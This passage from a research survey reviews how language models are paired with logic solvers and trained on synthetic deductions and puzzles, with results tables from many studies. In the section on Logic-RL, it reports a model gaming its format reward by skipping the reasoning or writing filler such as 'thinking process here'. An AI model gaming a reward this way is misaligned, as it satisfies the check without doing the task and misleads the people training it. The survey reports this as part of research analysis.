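Equivalence is a fair test only if both formulas use the same vocabulary. Brunello and colleagues note that "Every student passed some exam" can become a formula about students, exams and a relation between them, or one with the single predicate PassedSomeExam. Both formulas can be faithful to the sentence even though they aren't equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore gave the model a fixed list of close to 200 predicates for each area of law.

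They tested the system on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The table gives the share of rules that passed:

| Rules and model | No repair | Redo all stages | Repair the diagnosed stage | Same, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
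| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Targeted repair worked best when the model diagnosed the fault well. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first translation 83% of the time on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, so its repairs amounted to starting over. Much of this was due to the prompt, which told the model to check the stages in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, the share on traffic rules fell from 84% to 9%. In repeat runs with Claude on the wildlife rules, targeted repair did no better than redoing everything, though it still needed fewer model calls.

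### Errors that survive the roundtrip

The pass rates measure whether two formulas agree, but the second formula is written from an English version of the first, without reference to the original text. Suppose the first translation leaves out the exception for divided roads. The English version and the second formula will then leave it out too, and Z3 will find no difference. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because the better the later stages are, the more reliably a mistake in the first translation passes.

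Many of the repairs leave the first formula unchanged, although it is the one a user wants. Claude placed the fault in the first translation in only 25% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 32% on wildlife rules. The other repairs changed the back-translation or the second formula. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% may therefore come from correcting the steps used to test the translation rather than the translation itself.

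A small human check is consistent with this. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only a minor detail wrong. A failure is therefore a poor reason to discard a translation, although a pass is some evidence that it is faithful.

Comparing the back-translation with the original English could catch the missing exception. The team did this with a small model trained to recognize entailment and contradiction between sentences, but only to analyse the results. Before any repair, the model rated the two texts as contradictory or unrelated for 15.1% of the rules that passed and 24.1% of those that failed. These ratings are rough, because the model often treated a wordy back-translation as a stricter rule even when the formula was faithful.

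For 26 rules, every kind of repair failed with at least one of the models. Some needed a predicate missing from the list, and others had nested conditions, exceptions, or a numerical limit that depends on something else. These are common features of legal writing, so more rounds of repair would probably not help much.

### Testing a formula on concrete cases

In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025) built a solver pipeline that uses examples to check translations. For each constraint in its translation, the model writes one example that satisfies the English condition and one that violates it, and turns both into formulas. Z3 then tests whether the constraint allows the first example and rules out the second.

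One of their examples is the law school condition that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation says only that there is some type of machine that they don't both repair. The good example, in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, fits this formula. The bad example, in which both repair televisions, also fits because radios could be the type they don't both repair, so the test exposes the error. The model then receives the failed example and corrects the constraint, the definitions or the example itself.

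With GPT-4, the system marked an answer as verified only if every example behaved as expected and the program met some conditions on its form. The last column below follows from the other figures:

| Test set | Overall accuracy | Verified | Right among verified | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% | about 65% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% | about 75% |

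Raza and Milic-Frayling found that the few verified answers marked wrong were marked that way because of errors in the test sets, which would make every verified answer right. On AR-LSAT, they confirmed this against the original exam key. However, the system left at least three quarters of the answers on these sets unverified, and with GPT-3.5 it verified none of its AR-LSAT answers. As in *Beyond Self-Refinement*, trying several translations helped more than repairing one. On AR-LSAT, varying the randomness of the model's output added 10.0 points to accuracy, and repair added 6.1.

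Tests with two examples per constraint missed five wrong answers from GPT-3.5. One translation treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example described someone who was nice but not kind. Another turned "Fiona is quiet" into its opposite, and the model made the same mistake in the example, so the two agreed. Two translations added constraints that the text did not support.

### Asking the user what a sentence means

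Some sentences have more than one reasonable translation. In ordinary use, "x is positive" may or may not include zero, and rereading the sentence won't settle which the writer meant. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, deal with this in a tool called Monty, which translates programmers' statements about Java code into assertions that a computer can test. (This is a different Liu from the one behind Safe.)

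One of the statements is that inserting an item into a list at a valid index puts the item at that index. Monty has a language model write five candidate assertions, and then tests each in two ways:

- It runs the code on automatically generated inputs to find out whether the assertion compiles, whether evaluating it causes a crash, and whether the code satisfies it.
- A language model describes the assertion in English and compares the description with the original, clause by clause. It gives a score from −1 to 1, which Monty averages over eight runs. Candidates below 0.6 drop out.

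In the example, one candidate is eliminated because it omits insertion at the end of the list, where the index equals the list's length before the insertion.

An assertion may be meant to reveal a bug, so the code may not satisfy what the programmer wrote. Monty therefore keeps both the highest-scoring candidate that the code passes and the highest-scoring one that it fails. If both exist, Monty searches for an input on which they give different results and asks the programmer whether the intended statement holds there, so the programmer doesn't have to read the two formulas. For the list, that input is an empty value (null), which only one candidate handles correctly.

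The team tested Monty on 541 statements with known correct assertions. On the main set of 416, the first candidate from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss was right 85.3% of the time. Monty raised this to 89.7%, and 92.8% of the assertions it returned were right. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%, but 91.6% of the returned assertions were right because Monty withheld about 70 answers. Stronger models made fewer errors for Monty to correct. On a sample of 96 statements, the first candidate from Claude Opus 4.8 was right for 87, and Monty with the same model was right for 88.

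Monty did worst on 66 deliberately wrong or misleading statements. Qwen2.5-Coder's first candidate was right for 16.7% of them, while the candidate Monty chose was right for only 7.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write assertions that look valid. This tendency resembles the silent correction that FaithformBench found in mathematics, and choosing among candidates cannot undo a correction that all of them contain.

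The questions themselves played a small part, because only nine of the 416 main tasks required one and had a correct candidate to choose. A program with access to the correct assertion answered in place of the user, so the experiment does not measure how often a real programmer would answer correctly.

### Which errors each method can catch

No experiment has run all these methods on the same faulty translations, but how they work determines much of what they can find:

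| Error | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed formula | A missing bracket | The solver's error message |
| Contradictory constraints | A dog with no body | A consistency test, with a minimal core to locate the conflict |
| Reversed relation or wrong quantifier | Ana to the right of Ben | Concrete examples |
| Missing condition | No rule about Cem and seat 1 | Comparing the back-translation with the text |
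| Two reasonable readings | "Positive" | A question to the user about a case where they differ |

The seating puzzle shows why the third and fourth rows need different methods. If the model wrongly writes ana > ben, a roundtrip will probably translate the formula into "Ana sits to the right of Ben" and back into the same formula, so the check misses the error. An example with Ana in seat 1 and Ben in seat 2 exposes the error because it fits the puzzle but violates the formula.

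If the model leaves out the rule that Cem cannot have seat 1, examples don't help, because the system writes them only for the constraints it has. Comparing the back-translation with the puzzle could reveal the missing rule, but this depends on a language model's judgement. Monty's clause-by-clause score distinguished right candidates from wrong ones only moderately well, at 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

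These methods, like LINC's majority vote, can all miss a misreading that the model repeats every time, such as multiplying by four in the problem about Martin's bells. Examples from the same model may contain the same misreading, and Monty asks the user only when two candidates disagree.

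## How are models taught formal reasoning during training?

A solver pipeline needs a faithful translation every time someone uses it. Training moves the formal work to an earlier stage, where the model learns from deductions that a program has generated, records of a solver at work, or puzzles whose answers a program can grade. After training, the model answers on its own.

### Imitating generated deductions

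Human writing gives models poor practice in deduction because people leave out obvious premises and often argue badly. A program can instead generate any number of correct examples. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained models, which they called RuleTakers, on such examples. Their generator randomly creates up to 16 facts and nine rules in logical notation, derives everything that follows, picks statements to ask about, and translates the result into simple English. One example includes "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", so "Bob is green" is true. Any statement that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

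Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa to answer questions with only true or false. When trained on questions that needed up to three steps, it got 97.6% of five-step questions right, compared with 37.2% when trained on up to two steps. A version trained only on questions answered directly in the text scored 11.2% on five-step questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had presumably learned to treat any statement missing from the text as false, which is usually wrong for five-step questions. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the models reproduce a formal reasoner's answers, and left open whether any of them reason.

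RuleTaker's examples use only if–then rules and about a hundred hand-picked words. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, built a more general generator, Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), which also makes the model write the proof. It draws on the basic inference rules of first-order logic. Because those rules are complete, any valid argument can be broken down into enough steps that use them. Two of the simplest are:

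- From F and F → G, conclude G (modus ponens).
- From F ∧ G, conclude G (and-elimination).

An invented example shows how the generator works:

1. **It grows a proof tree.** It starts from a conclusion C and picks a rule that could produce it, such as modus ponens, which needs B and B → C. It then picks a rule that could produce B, such as and-elimination, which needs A ∧ B. The formulas at the tips of the tree, A ∧ B and B → C, become the given facts. (The real generator also works forwards from premises and builds more complicated formulas.)
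2. **It adds distractors.** These are formulas that look like the needed ones but play no part in the proof.
3. **It fills in random content.** Each letter becomes an arbitrary statement, and each formula gets one of several English wordings.
4. **It sets the answer.** The conclusion as it stands is "proved", and its negation is "disproved". If the generator deletes a needed fact, the answer is "unknown".

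The finished problem might look like this, with the hypothesis "The violin retires":

| Fact | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The lantern sneezes and the harbour is plaid. | A ∧ B | Needed |
| If the harbour is plaid, the violin retires. | B → C | Needed |
| If the violin retires, the harbour is plaid. | C → B | Distractor |
| If the harbour is plaid and the kettle hums, the painter wakes. | (B ∧ D) → E | Distractor |

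The model has to write that the harbour is plaid (from the first fact), that the violin therefore retires (from the second), and that the hypothesis is proved.

Each design choice is meant to block a way of guessing. Nothing the model has read about violins or harbours will help it here, so it has to rely on the form of the sentences. Without distractors, it could assume that every fact belongs in the proof and join them all up. The last distractor guards against drawing a conclusion from half of the premises it needs, which Morishita's team found models often did in preliminary tests. If the hypothesis were "The painter wakes", the right answer would be "unknown", because we aren't told that the kettle hums. The variety of rules keeps the model from learning one pattern of argument and applying it everywhere.

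The 2023 results were mixed. The team first trained T5, a small language model, on one kind of problem, then gave it 300 examples of another kind and measured how often its proofs were correct. Training first on RuleTaker's problems did not help T5 with a simplified version of FLD (54.5%, against 54.7% without it), but training first on that version helped somewhat with RuleTaker's problems (76.7% against 70.1%). On EntailmentBank, a set of proofs written by people, FLD's richer rules gave no advantage over RuleTaker's. On the easiest task, T5 scored 36.8% without training on either, 39.2% after FLD and 39.4% after RuleTaker.

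Long proofs were the main difficulty. Having about ten rules to choose from at each step instead of two increases the number of possible eight-step proofs, very roughly, from 2⁸ (256) to 10⁸ (100 million). A T5 model trained on proofs of up to eight steps got 95.9% of one-step proofs right, 23.7% of three-step proofs and almost none of six steps or more. GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt and no special training, answered 52.4% of FLD problems correctly but got both the answer and the proof right on only 12.8%. Guessing would get a third of the answers right, which explains part of that gap.

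### What the 2024 version added

A year later, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) tried the method on much larger models in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, calling it Additional Logic Training. The new problems drew on about 100,000 words and 50 rules. Each had up to 20 distractors, including many like the one about the kettle. The team trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 100,000 problems, using each problem once.

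Training on invented facts could damage what a model knows about the world, so the training included two precautions. The model learned to produce only the proof steps and the verdict, not the invented facts. The training method also penalized large changes to the model's original parameters. Without this penalty, the model did worse than it had before this training.

With both precautions, average scores rose in every group of benchmarks:

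| Benchmarks | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 → 52.2 | 57.4 → 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 → 43.2 | 60.0 → 63.3 |
| Coding | 35.4 → 38.0 | 46.2 → 52.4 |
| Everyday inference between sentences | 65.4 → 70.7 | 73.7 → 76.1 |
| Other subjects | 60.7 → 61.5 | 67.7 → 68.5 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 47.9 → 52.0 | 60.0 → 64.4 |

The gain of "up to 30 points" that the paper highlights is the largest on any single logic benchmark; the larger model's average gain in logic was 8.7 points. The overall gain was about the same for both model sizes, so the practice still helped the larger model despite its extra knowledge. Gains in other subjects were small, as one would expect where questions mainly test knowledge. Neither Llama model is a reasoning model, so these figures don't show how much the same practice would improve one.

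To find out which design choices mattered, Morishita and colleagues trained the smaller model on versions of the problems that each lacked one of them:

| Training problems | Logic | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 52.2 | 52.0 |
| 100 words instead of about 100,000 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| No distractors | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Two rules instead of about 50 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.5 | 51.1 |
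| One wording for each formula | 52.2 | 51.3 |

They conclude that every choice is essential, but the logic scores support that for only some of them. Distractors mattered most, followed by the variety of rules. Cutting the vocabulary to 100 words or using a single wording made no difference to those scores. The 2023 experiments also found that varied wording added nothing, probably because models learn it from ordinary text. The vocabulary test doesn't show whether invented content works better than realistic content, because it compares a large invented vocabulary with a small one, and even 100 words can combine into sentences that no one has written before.

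### Imitating a solver

FLD's proofs are tidy because the generator knows the answer in advance. A solver has to search for it, and its working includes dead ends. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, trained a model called LoGiPT to imitate that working. (This is neither of the Fengs mentioned earlier.)

Pyke, the solver that Logic-LM used for facts and if–then rules, normally returns only an answer. The team changed its source code so that it also printed each action. For a problem in which Dave is furry and all furry people are quiet, part of the record looks roughly like this:

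```
Use rule 1: Furry(x) → Quiet(x)
Bind x to Dave
New fact: Quiet(Dave)
Unbind x
Finish rule 1
```

"Bind" means that the solver tries a particular individual in the rule. If that individual fails any of the rule's conditions, the record also shows the solver undoing the binding.

To obtain these records, the team had GPT-4 translate the training problems into Pyke's language and discarded the translations that did not run. This left 41,433 problems from ProofWriter and 15,940 from PrOntoQA. They then trained three open models with 13 billion parameters to read a problem in English, define the predicates, list the facts and rules in formal notation, write out the solver's steps and answer the question.

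The best of the three LoGiPT models in the standard format answered 89.5% of ProofWriter questions correctly, about 10 points more than Logic-LM with GPT-4. On PrOntoQA, the best scored 96.4%, which was 13 points more than Logic-LM but slightly less than GPT-4 with ordinary chain of thought. The comparison favours LoGiPT because it was trained on tens of thousands of problems from the same generators, while GPT-4 was given only a few examples in its prompt. The results also don't show that imitating a solver works better than using one, since LINC with GPT-4 scored higher still on its own selection of ProofWriter questions.

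When the team asked Vicuna-13B, one of the three models, to translate ProofWriter problems into input for the solver Pyke, only 17% of the translations would run. LoGiPT doesn't use a solver at run time, so its formal notation doesn't have to be parsed, and a misplaced bracket no longer prevents an answer. Users also don't have to install or call a separate program.

LoGiPT loses the solver's guarantee of correct inference. Pyke applies a rule correctly every time, whereas a model imitating Pyke may overlook a fact, bind a variable to the wrong name, or state a new fact that doesn't follow, and then continue as if the step were correct. The model can also still make translation errors, because it lists the facts and rules itself, and a solver pipeline would have rejected some of the bad translations. It also has to write out every fact that follows from the text before it considers the question,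 which is slow for a language model.

LoGiPT's accuracy depended heavily on the format of its training data. When Feng and colleagues replaced the formal notation in the training records with plain English, accuracy on ProofWriter fell from 89.5% to 52.3% for the best model and from about 81% to 66.3% for the other two. Training on both problem sets together lowered accuracy on each. The two sets phrase their rules differently ("Every A is B" in one, "If someone is A, then they are B" in the other) and differ on whether an unprovable statement counts as false or unknown.

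Newer models may not need training to work in this style. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) adds a few examples with numbered rules and a running list of derived facts to the prompt. On ProofWriter, the paper reports improvements of 15% to 22% over ordinary chain of thought with three open models. On FOLIO, the strict format sometimes hurt performance because it kept the model from using unstated facts, such as that a famous tennis player is an athlete.

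### Rewarding right answers to puzzles

Both kinds of imitation need worked solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade the result. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against others that the model wrote to the same puzzle:

1. The model writes several answers, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
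3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than the group's average:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in those with a negative one.

Suppose the model writes four answers and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5:

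| Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

If three of the four were right, the right answers would each get about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer result has more influence. To limit each update, the method stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A penalty can also keep the model close to its starting point.

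If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Training therefore needs puzzles that the model solves some of the time, which is one reason developers like generated puzzles with adjustable difficulty. *SynLogic* (2025) generates 35 kinds of puzzle and caps the difficulty of each kind at the highest level where one of two strong reasoning models can still solve some puzzles within ten attempts.

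The reward depends only on the final answer, so the method cannot distinguish a sound argument from a lucky one. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle about two islanders, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A sound solution could begin with the assumption that Zoey is a knight. Oliver would then be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible. Zoey is therefore a knave, and because her statement is false, Oliver is a knight.

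Another answer might read: "Oliver describes himself as a knight, so he is one. Zoey denies it, so she is a knave." The conclusion is right, but the reasoning is invalid. If these were the first two answers in the table, both would get an advantage of +1, and training would make every step of the invalid argument more likely. In this way, answer-only training could make Chen, Zhou and Zhang's model far more accurate on hard ProverQA problems while most of its right answers still lacked valid reasoning.

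### What Logic-RL and Enigmata trained on

Xie and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, each with three to seven islanders. The model gained 1 point for following the required format and lost 1 for breaking it. It also gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 for an answer the scoring program couldn't read.

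The format rules needed several revisions because the model's outputs could satisfy early versions in unintended ways. The model skipped the reasoning, repeated the question or wrote a phrase like "thinking process here" in place of the reasoning. The final rules prevented this, but they checked only that the model had written some reasoning, not that it was valid.

Accuracy rose from 19% to 89% on average, and from 1% to 67% on puzzles with eight islanders, one more than in training. Answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and the model gradually began to check its work and try alternatives, although the training data contained no examples of either. The longer answers did not cause the improvement. In a separate comparison, one model's answers got shorter as its accuracy rose, and another's got longer with no gain in accuracy.

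GRPO did worst of the three algorithms the team compared, so they used a modified version of another, REINFORCE++. Other researchers have used group-relative training on the same kind of puzzle, as in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), again rewarding only the format and the final answer.

Enigmata, a larger collection from 2025, has 36 families of puzzles, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, each with a program that checks answers. Most are not logic problems in the narrow sense. *SAT-RL* describes the test set as having 1,901 puzzles, of which 180 fall under "logic", 539 are grid puzzles, and 402 involve sequences of moves.

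A verifiable reward can be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several repairs that a later team made to its own copy of Enigmata. The team removed the crosswords, which contained made-up filler letters. In two other puzzle families, the checker accepted only one stored solution, although others were valid. A model that found another valid solution would have received a reward of 0 and, if other answers in its group were rewarded, a negative advantage, so training would have steered it away from a correct answer.

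### Do the gains reach other subjects?

In Logic-RL, a model trained only on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved its scores by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. Xie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned general ways of solving problems.

They also concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model generalize, while training by imitation leads it to memorize. They trained the same starting model by imitation, fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, and tested both methods on new puzzles and on training puzzles with small changes, such as reordered statements. Imitation raised accuracy on new puzzles only slightly, and the model increasingly failed on altered versions of puzzles it had solved. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, with little sign of memorization.

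Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues found the earlier evidence on mathematics unconvincing in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). Enigmata's training included mathematics problems, so the gain could have come from those. Logic-RL's test mainly counted single attempts, which can't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or just solves more consistently the ones it could already solve sometimes. The team therefore gave each model 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard OlymMATH problems and counted the problems it solved at least once.

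Their model, OLMo3 with seven billion parameters, practised on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics. It first imitated correct puzzle solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model and then went through reinforcement learning, in one of two versions:

| Stage | Problems solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After imitation | 23% |
| After imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
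| After imitation and reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 36% |

The bonus rewarded correct answers whose reasoning the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. The team added it because ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model less flexible. On the mathematics problems, the model's unbroken runs of calculating and checking had doubled in length, but it proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. The bonus largely restored both habits.

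With only 100 problems, a gain of six or seven points could be partly chance, but a rise from 16% to 36% is hard to explain by chance. The gains on two other sets of mathematics problems were smaller. For example, the share of 123 competition problems solved rose from 46.3% after imitation to 49.6% with the bonus. The bonus also helped only modestly when the model had one attempt, which is what most users would give it.

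These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models only memorize when they learn by imitation, because imitating puzzle solutions raised mathematics scores about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did afterwards. Additional Logic Training, which uses only imitation, also improved mathematics scores. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues' model imitated its own shortest correct answers, from which it could learn little new, whereas Maniparambil and colleagues used a stronger model's full solutions.

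Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards transfers widely. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions they were trained from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects used for training and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. Twelve got worse outside their training subjects, but six of those also got worse in the subjects they were trained on. One other model gained 24 points outside its training subjects.

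Because these models differed in many ways, the team also ran its own experiment. They used GRPO to train a small reasoning model on 40,000 problems from one field: mathematics, code or questions that need specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics raised accuracy by 3.1 points in mathematics and lowered it by 1.8 points elsewhere. It did help with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over only between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. But the result depends somewhat on the starting model. When they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

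Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, found much broader transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts, and changed only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. In some runs, a program checked the final answer. In others, a reward model (a language model trained on human preferences) scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. Three of the models compare as follows:

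| Test | Before training | Mathematics, checked by a program | Conversation, scored by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved performance on code and conversation, and training on conversation improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The program that checked answers was not essential even for mathematics. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with the reward model and kept the mathematics prompts, the MATH-500 score fell by only one point.

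The two studies started from different kinds of model, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues excluded models that had only been trained to predict text, while the other study used Qwen3-4B-Base, which is close to that state. A model with little training in answering requests can improve with almost any training that rewards good answers. This cannot be the full explanation, because most of the improvement on MATH-500 came from fewer reasoning errors and very little came from better formatting.

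The two studies' results on questions that depend on knowledge are more similar than they appear. The GPQA score did not change after training on mathematics with a program checking the answers, and it fell to 38.9% after similar training on questions from many subjects with another model checking the answers. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics and code doesn't help in medicine or law. Neither study trained on logic puzzles, and Maniparambil and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained model on mathematics and larger puzzles, so it is unclear whether training on puzzles would help in medicine or law.

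## Does a solver still help models that have been trained to reason?

In 2023, solvers improved the answers of models such as GPT-4, which were not trained to write long chains of thought. A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes in deduction, so a solver has fewer to prevent, but the model can still mistranslate the problem into formal logic.

### Little difference on the standard tests

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared chain of thought with a solver pipeline on the same problems. These were 600 problems from ProofWriter and 500 from PrOntoQA, all from the sets that need up to five inferences, and 300 ordering puzzles from LogicalDeduction. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with no repairs or voting. The chain-of-thought prompt only told the model to think step by step. The solver prompt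 included three worked translations, and a fixed program converted the model's formulas into the solver's syntax.

The table gives accuracy for chain of thought, then for the solver pipeline, averaged over three runs:

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 99.7% → 98.7% |
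| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.9% → 98.6% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.6% |

The solver changed average accuracy across the three tests by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. Logic-LM had gained about 12 points with GPT-4 on both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction.

PrOntoQA is saturated, and LogicalDeduction nearly is. On ProofWriter, all four pipelines stopped at almost the same score, which suggests that the same thing limited them all. A flaw in the conversion program is a more likely cause than the problems themselves, because GPT-5 scored 99.6% by chain of thought when its prompt included worked examples. That score also means that GPT-5's tiny gain from the solver disappears when both methods get examples. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) similarly reports that on many reasoning tests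 the leading scores are close to 100% and even mid-ranking models cluster together.

A model can get a perfect score and still make reasoning errors. In one LogicalDeduction puzzle, which stated that a limousine is older than a sedan, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the limousine is newer but still chose the right answer. In Logic-LM's puzzle about the golfers, the same kind of reversal led to a wrong answer.

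### Smaller models and failed translations

Wang and colleagues also tested smaller models:

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 97.6% | 86.3% → 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5% → 88.8% | 98.8% → 89.6% | 89.0% → 80.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98.8% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 59.0% | 98.0% → 74.0% |

The paper concludes that mid-sized open models with a solver come close to GPT-5. Qwen3-32B's results fit this conclusion, but Gemma 3 lost eight or nine points on two of the three tests.

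GPT-5 nano's scores of 45.0% on ProofWriter and 59.0% on PrOntoQA mostly reflect guessing. When a formalization would not run, the pipeline picked an answer at random, which is right a third of the time on ProofWriter and half the time on PrOntoQA. Assuming every formalization that ran gave the right answer, only about 18% of formalizations ran on each dataset. Yet in *Prove What You Can*, GPT-5 nano scored 99.1% on a different sample of ProofWriter problems by translating each one for Prover9, so it can formalize such problems. The difference probably lies in the prompt and the required format.

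The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 produced almost no formalizations that ran, because they kept trying to solve the problem in ordinary language instead of translating it for the solver.

Because the pipeline guesses when the solver returns no answer, any accuracy above chance comes from the solver. A real system would do better to fall back on chain of thought in those cases, as Logic-LM did. For GPT-5 nano, that would have recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

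### Longer deductions

Because the public tests stop at about five inferences, Wang and colleagues generated longer problems with the method behind ProverQA. A program builds a proof, and a language model turns its formulas into a short story. There were 300 problems at each of five levels. The last two columns leave out the problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", and follow from the published figures:

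| Inference steps | Chain of thought | Solver pipeline | Chain of thought, true or false only | Solver pipeline, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67.2% | 74.7% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36.5% | 57.5% |

The solver pipeline's accuracy fell from 96.0% on the easiest problems to 73.7% on those needing 14 to 17 steps, while chain of thought fell from 95.3% to 59.3%. The gap between the methods was under one point up to five steps and over 14 points at the deepest level. The figures in the paper's summary, 76.7% for the solver pipeline and 62.2% for chain of thought, are the share of its easiest-level accuracy that each method retained at the deepest level, not the share of problems it got right.

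Overall accuracy understates the decline because it includes problems whose correct answer is "uncertain". At the deepest level, both methods got at least 94% of these problems right, probably because a failed proof attempt tends to end in "uncertain" anyway. On problems with a definite answer, chain of thought was right little more than a third of the time.

Random guessing can't explain much of the solver pipeline's decline. If many formalizations had failed to run, the guesses would often have been wrong on the "uncertain" problems too, but the pipeline missed only 2 of those 119. Most of its errors must come from formalizations that ran but lacked something the proof needed. Wang and colleagues found that longer problems made it harder for the model to use predicates consistently and fill in their arguments correctly.

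They also added distractors to the problems with six to nine steps. Copies of facts and rules with other people's names in them had no clear effect on either method. But adding more irrelevant facts and rules that formed an argument of their own lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 77.0% with chain of thought and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver. A solver can ignore a correctly translated rule that the proof doesn't need, but a model may follow it and get the answer wrong.

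Some features of the design favour the solver. The generator uses only four forms of statement: "if A then B", "A or B", "if A and B then C", and "if A or B then C". The sentences also started out as formulas, so they are easy to turn back into formulas. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the solver's advantage as an upper bound.

Their filter, however, may have favored chain of thought. They discarded any problem on which a solver, using the original formulas, and a language model, reading the English, gave different answers. This removed badly worded problems, but also well-worded ones that the language model got wrong. A model had therefore already answered every remaining problem correctly from the text.

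### Errors per inference and errors per sentence

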